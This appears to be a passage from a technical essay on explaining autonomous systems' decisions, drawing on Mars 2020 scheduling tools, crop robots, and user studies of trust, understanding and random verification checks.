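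A language model can turn any of this material into ordinary prose and answer follow-up questions. Given the complete trace, it mostly has to rephrase what is there, but if it receives only the camera image and the fact that the robot stopped, its explanation of the cause is a guess.

### Plausible accounts of the wrong cause

Suppose the robot in the corn stopped because a motor was too hot. A language model that receives only the image may well attribute the stop to the gap, since gaps often do cause trouble for crop robots. The operator steers past the gap and hands back control, but the hot motor stops the robot again a few metres later. The mistake is hard to notice because the explanation is fluent and consistent with everything in the image.

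*Explain Yourself* (Patron and Hastie, 2018) describes a chat interface through which operators can ask what a remote vehicle is doing and why. The interface relies on a model of the vehicle's behaviour, built by having an expert talk through a mission aloud and explain each action. This method works with any autonomy software because it doesn't depend on the software's inner workings. Patron and Hastie expected the explanations to suit operators, who come from the same group of users as the expert. But the expert is interpreting behaviour from outside, so a sensible explanation can still differ from what the software did.

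Another approach trains a simpler "surrogate" model to imitate the vehicle's decisions and explains the surrogate instead. SRPE's *Explainable AI and Autonomy for the Maritime Domain* describes such work on underwater vehicles, including a trial on the Charles River in Boston. If a vehicle stops in 4% of its decisions, a surrogate that always predicts "continue" agrees with it 96% of the time but can't explain any of the stops. Developers should therefore report agreement separately for the decisions people are likely to ask about, such as stops.

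Testers can check whether an account is faithful, meaning that it gives the real cause, by experimenting on the decision software:

1. Remove the stated cause from the recorded data and rerun the decision. If the account blames the gap, fill in the missing plants and leave everything else alone. The robot should now continue.
2. Change something the account leaves out, such as the motor temperature. The decision should stay the same.
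3. Stage stops with a known cause, for example by secretly lowering one limit, and count how many accounts name it.

The first test can reject a correct account if the stop had two causes. If the motor is hot and the lidar is covered, the robot stays where it is after someone clears the lidar, so testers also have to remove causes in combination. The third test needs many staged stops, because even if all thirty of thirty accounts were correct, the true error rate could still be almost one in ten by the 95% bound used earlier.

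### Crosscheck and the Mars 2020 schedule

When an activity doesn't fit into the schedule of the Mars 2020 rover Perseverance, its planners need to know why. They have a tool that finds the cause by rerunning the scheduling software. The software's core method is to place activities in order of priority and never move one after placing it. Copilot, a program on Earth, already used this method to schedule the rover's heating and sleep before the On Board Planner began to decide when the rover heats, sleeps and works.

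Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, describe Crosscheck, which answers that question as follows:

1. It reruns the scheduler with shorter lists of activities to find the earliest point at which the activity no longer fits.
2. For each requirement, it works out the times at which the activity could meet it.
3. It looks for the smallest set of requirements that have no time in common. In realistic plans, the set never had more than three members.
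4. If the requirements do have a time in common, it reports what else ruled that time out, such as too little battery charge or too little time for heating.

Suppose an observation with the rover's arm must start between 10:00 and 11:00 but also has to follow a drive that ends at 11:30. Crosscheck would show the conflict, and the planner could then allow a later start or schedule the drive earlier. In another of the tool's examples, an activity requires the rover's drill to be stowed, but no earlier activity stows it. These explanations show what stopped the activity and what might let it go ahead, although in 2020 planners still had to work out the exact change themselves.

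Even an exact calculation can lead users to the wrong activity. When the battery was too low, Crosscheck listed everything that had used energy earlier, starting with the activities that had used the most. But if the battery had been full at noon, the morning's activities could not have caused a shortage at three, and a planner could have rescheduled a morning drive for no benefit. Agrawal and colleagues recognised that the list included such activities and planned to remove them.

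The science planners tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions during its development. In most cases they could clearly tell what to change from its short notes alone, though they needed training in terms such as "valid intervals". Yelamanchili (2021) confirms that the tool was part of the ground system soon after the rover landed. The planners' feedback is useful because they would do the real job, but Agrawal and colleagues don't say how many planners took part or compare their decisions with and without the tool.

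Explaining a decision made on Mars is harder because the simulation on Earth can produce a different schedule from the rover's. The simulation relies on predicted temperatures and battery charge (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025, *Simple Planner on Mars2020*). The rover also revises its schedule about 16 times a day, and the team has to limit how much data the rover sends back about each revision. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes a diagnostic tool that solves much of this problem by rerunning the rover's scheduling code from the conditions recorded at the time, so an engineer can follow every step of the decision. Engineers could do the same for a farm robot if it saved its sensor data, settings and software version whenever it stopped.

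### Studies with spacecraft and underwater-vehicle operators

Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2022), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, watched six people operate an imaginary spacecraft at Neptune over three days. Four worked on JPL flight projects and two belonged to the research team. The spacecraft's camera unexpectedly reset, so it photographed only the lower-priority target, and the participants had to work out what had happened. They generally succeeded, using mock-ups of the tools, which a facilitator operated for them. One engineer relied mainly on the timeline and error messages, then checked the messages against a plot of the spacecraft's resources. Experts can catch a bad explanation this way, but only if designers show the underlying data alongside it.

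Some studies measure whether people like or believe an explanation instead of whether it improves their decisions. Ramaswamy, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Automation in Spacecraft Activity Planning with Simulation and Visualization*, showed Mars 2020 operators how a schedule might vary. Their preliminary results suggest that this made operators more confident in the scheduler and more likely to adopt it. That helps a mission introduce new software, but a persuasive picture of a bad schedule could also make operators more confident.

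Robb, Liu and Hastie at Heriot-Watt University also tested understanding, by showing online participants videos of robots failing to complete an inspection, with differently worded explanations. Adding the mission's history increased trust and confidence and helped people keep an accurate idea of the robot's behaviour, but only if the explanation also gave the context. For the crop robot, "this is the third stop in the row" would probably be more useful with "the last two were also at gaps". The participants were not vehicle operators, who might already know the context and find the longer explanation a waste of time.

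*Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a Heriot-Watt thesis, compares model-generated explanations with template-based ones and identifies the styles that most improve people's situational awareness. It reports that both surrogate models and language models imitated the vehicle's decisions satisfactorily. A model that imitates decisions well may still give the wrong reasons for them, so its explanations would also need the tests above.

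### Agronomists who want a second opinion

Agronomists have tried explanations of plant-disease diagnoses, though not of a robot's decisions. In the master's dissertation *Design Principles for Explainable AI in Smart Farming* (Sequeira, 2025), nine farm professionals, mostly agronomists, used software that diagnosed diseases from photographs of leaves. They saw diagnoses without an explanation, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and with a picture of a similar case. Some of the diagnoses were deliberately wrong.

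| Explanation | Confidence in decision (1–7) | First choice of | Rejected a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 0 people | 0% |
| Heatmap | 5.6 | 2 people | 0% |
| Similar case | 5.9 | 7 people | 33% |

People felt more confident with the heatmap but were no better at spotting errors, which is worrying. One participant thought it showed temperature. Showing agronomists a similar case gives them something to compare with the leaf, which is closer to how they normally work.

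The 33% is weak evidence, however. It represents three people if all nine saw a wrong diagnosis with a similar case, but possibly only one if the wrong diagnoses were divided among the three conditions. The dissertation doesn't make clear which happened. Sequeira also acknowledges that the study didn't measure error detection systematically.

The participants' comments may be a better guide to design. They wanted to form their own view first, then use the software as a "second opinion", with more examples on request. They also wanted to know what to do next, such as how to treat the disease. For a crop robot, this suggests showing the operator the camera image before the robot's explanation, then offering the available actions.

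### Feeling of understanding and actual understanding

A study in a Spanish rehabilitation unit found that preference and confidence are poor substitutes for understanding. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nursing staff for five weeks while a robot patrolled patients' rooms and sent alerts about possible falls, people standing alone and closed doors. After some alerts, the staff could press an "explain me more" button. They repeatedly answered multiple-choice questions about the robot and rated their confidence in each answer.

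An introductory tutorial raised both felt understanding and the share of correct answers for the topics it covered. For topics it left out, felt understanding still rose from 0.16 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the share of correct answers rose only from 0.24 to 0.30, which could be due to chance. Each question had five options, so guessing would score about 0.2.

Using the robot didn't correct this false confidence. On topics staff had no way to learn about, those who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app felt surer of their answers (correlation 0.30) but got fewer right (−0.40). On topics they could have learned about, hours in the app correlated strongly with how well staff felt they understood (0.62) but only weakly with correct answers (0.10). Different people took part in different weeks and chose how much to use the app, so these correlations don't prove that use caused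 the false confidence.

One question was about how the robot detects a closed door. The button gave the explanation that the robot had found no path into the room. Someone who assumes the robot recognises the door itself wouldn't expect a trolley in the doorway to set off the same alert. An expert user of a field robot could easily hold a similar false belief for months if nothing contradicts it.

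Researchers can test whether an explanation works by asking people to predict the robot's behaviour in new cases. For example, after operators read why the crop robot stopped at a gap, researchers could ask them whether it would stop at the same gap if its lidar were clear, or at a smaller gap if its lidar were covered. If the explanation worked, the operators should predict more accurately than people who saw only the confidence score.

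### Fewer checks as the work becomes routine

Experts may also stop checking software that is usually right. Porfírio, Santos and Madeira (2026), in *Situational Vulnerability and Social Firewalls*, discussed this with four senior agronomists and nine students in Portugal. The group considered imaginary cases of vine disease. In their daily work, none had used software that explains its diagnoses.

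The agronomists expected to re-check every alert in the first year and then to become less careful as the system kept being right. They felt able to reject a wrong diagnosis of a familiar disease but were more inclined to trust the software about a rare one, where they would be least able to spot an error. A 95% confidence score could make even experienced people doubt their own inspection of a healthy-looking vine, and one said, "Even having experience, I will doubt myself."

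Agronomists might stay careful because they answer to the farmer if a treatment goes wrong. Porfírio and colleagues call this pressure a "social firewall", though they doubt it would be enough by itself over the years. Distrust might also keep users careful, since some participants, particularly students, suspected that fluent text from a language model was made up. The participants were a small group predicting their own behaviour, so their answers identify risks to study but don't show how common those risks are.

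The group proposed random field checks as a remedy. One student suggested that people should check at least 15 of every 100 diagnoses this way. Porfírio and colleagues add that the software could prompt these checks, especially for routine, high-confidence diagnoses, which people would otherwise be least likely to question.

Checking 15% of diagnoses is a reasonable way to keep people in practice, but it is a poor measure of accuracy when there are only 100 diagnoses. If five of them are wrong, 15 random checks have about a 56% chance of including at least one of the five. If none of the 15 checks finds an error, the error rate could still be as high as about 18%. After 1,000 diagnoses and 150 checks without an error, that upper limit falls to 2%. The precision of the estimate depends much more on the number of checks than on the percentage checked, so small farms would do better to pool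 their results, while a company with 10,000 diagnoses could learn enough from far fewer than 1,500 visits.

Random checks of a crop robot's decisions would have to include places where it kept going as well as places where it stopped. Otherwise nobody would look for seedlings it had flattened while reporting no problem. For some stops, an engineer should also rerun the decision from the log, because a person in the field can confirm that a row is blocked but not that the blockage caused the stop. Whoever makes a field check should write down what they see before reading the robot's explanation or confidence score.
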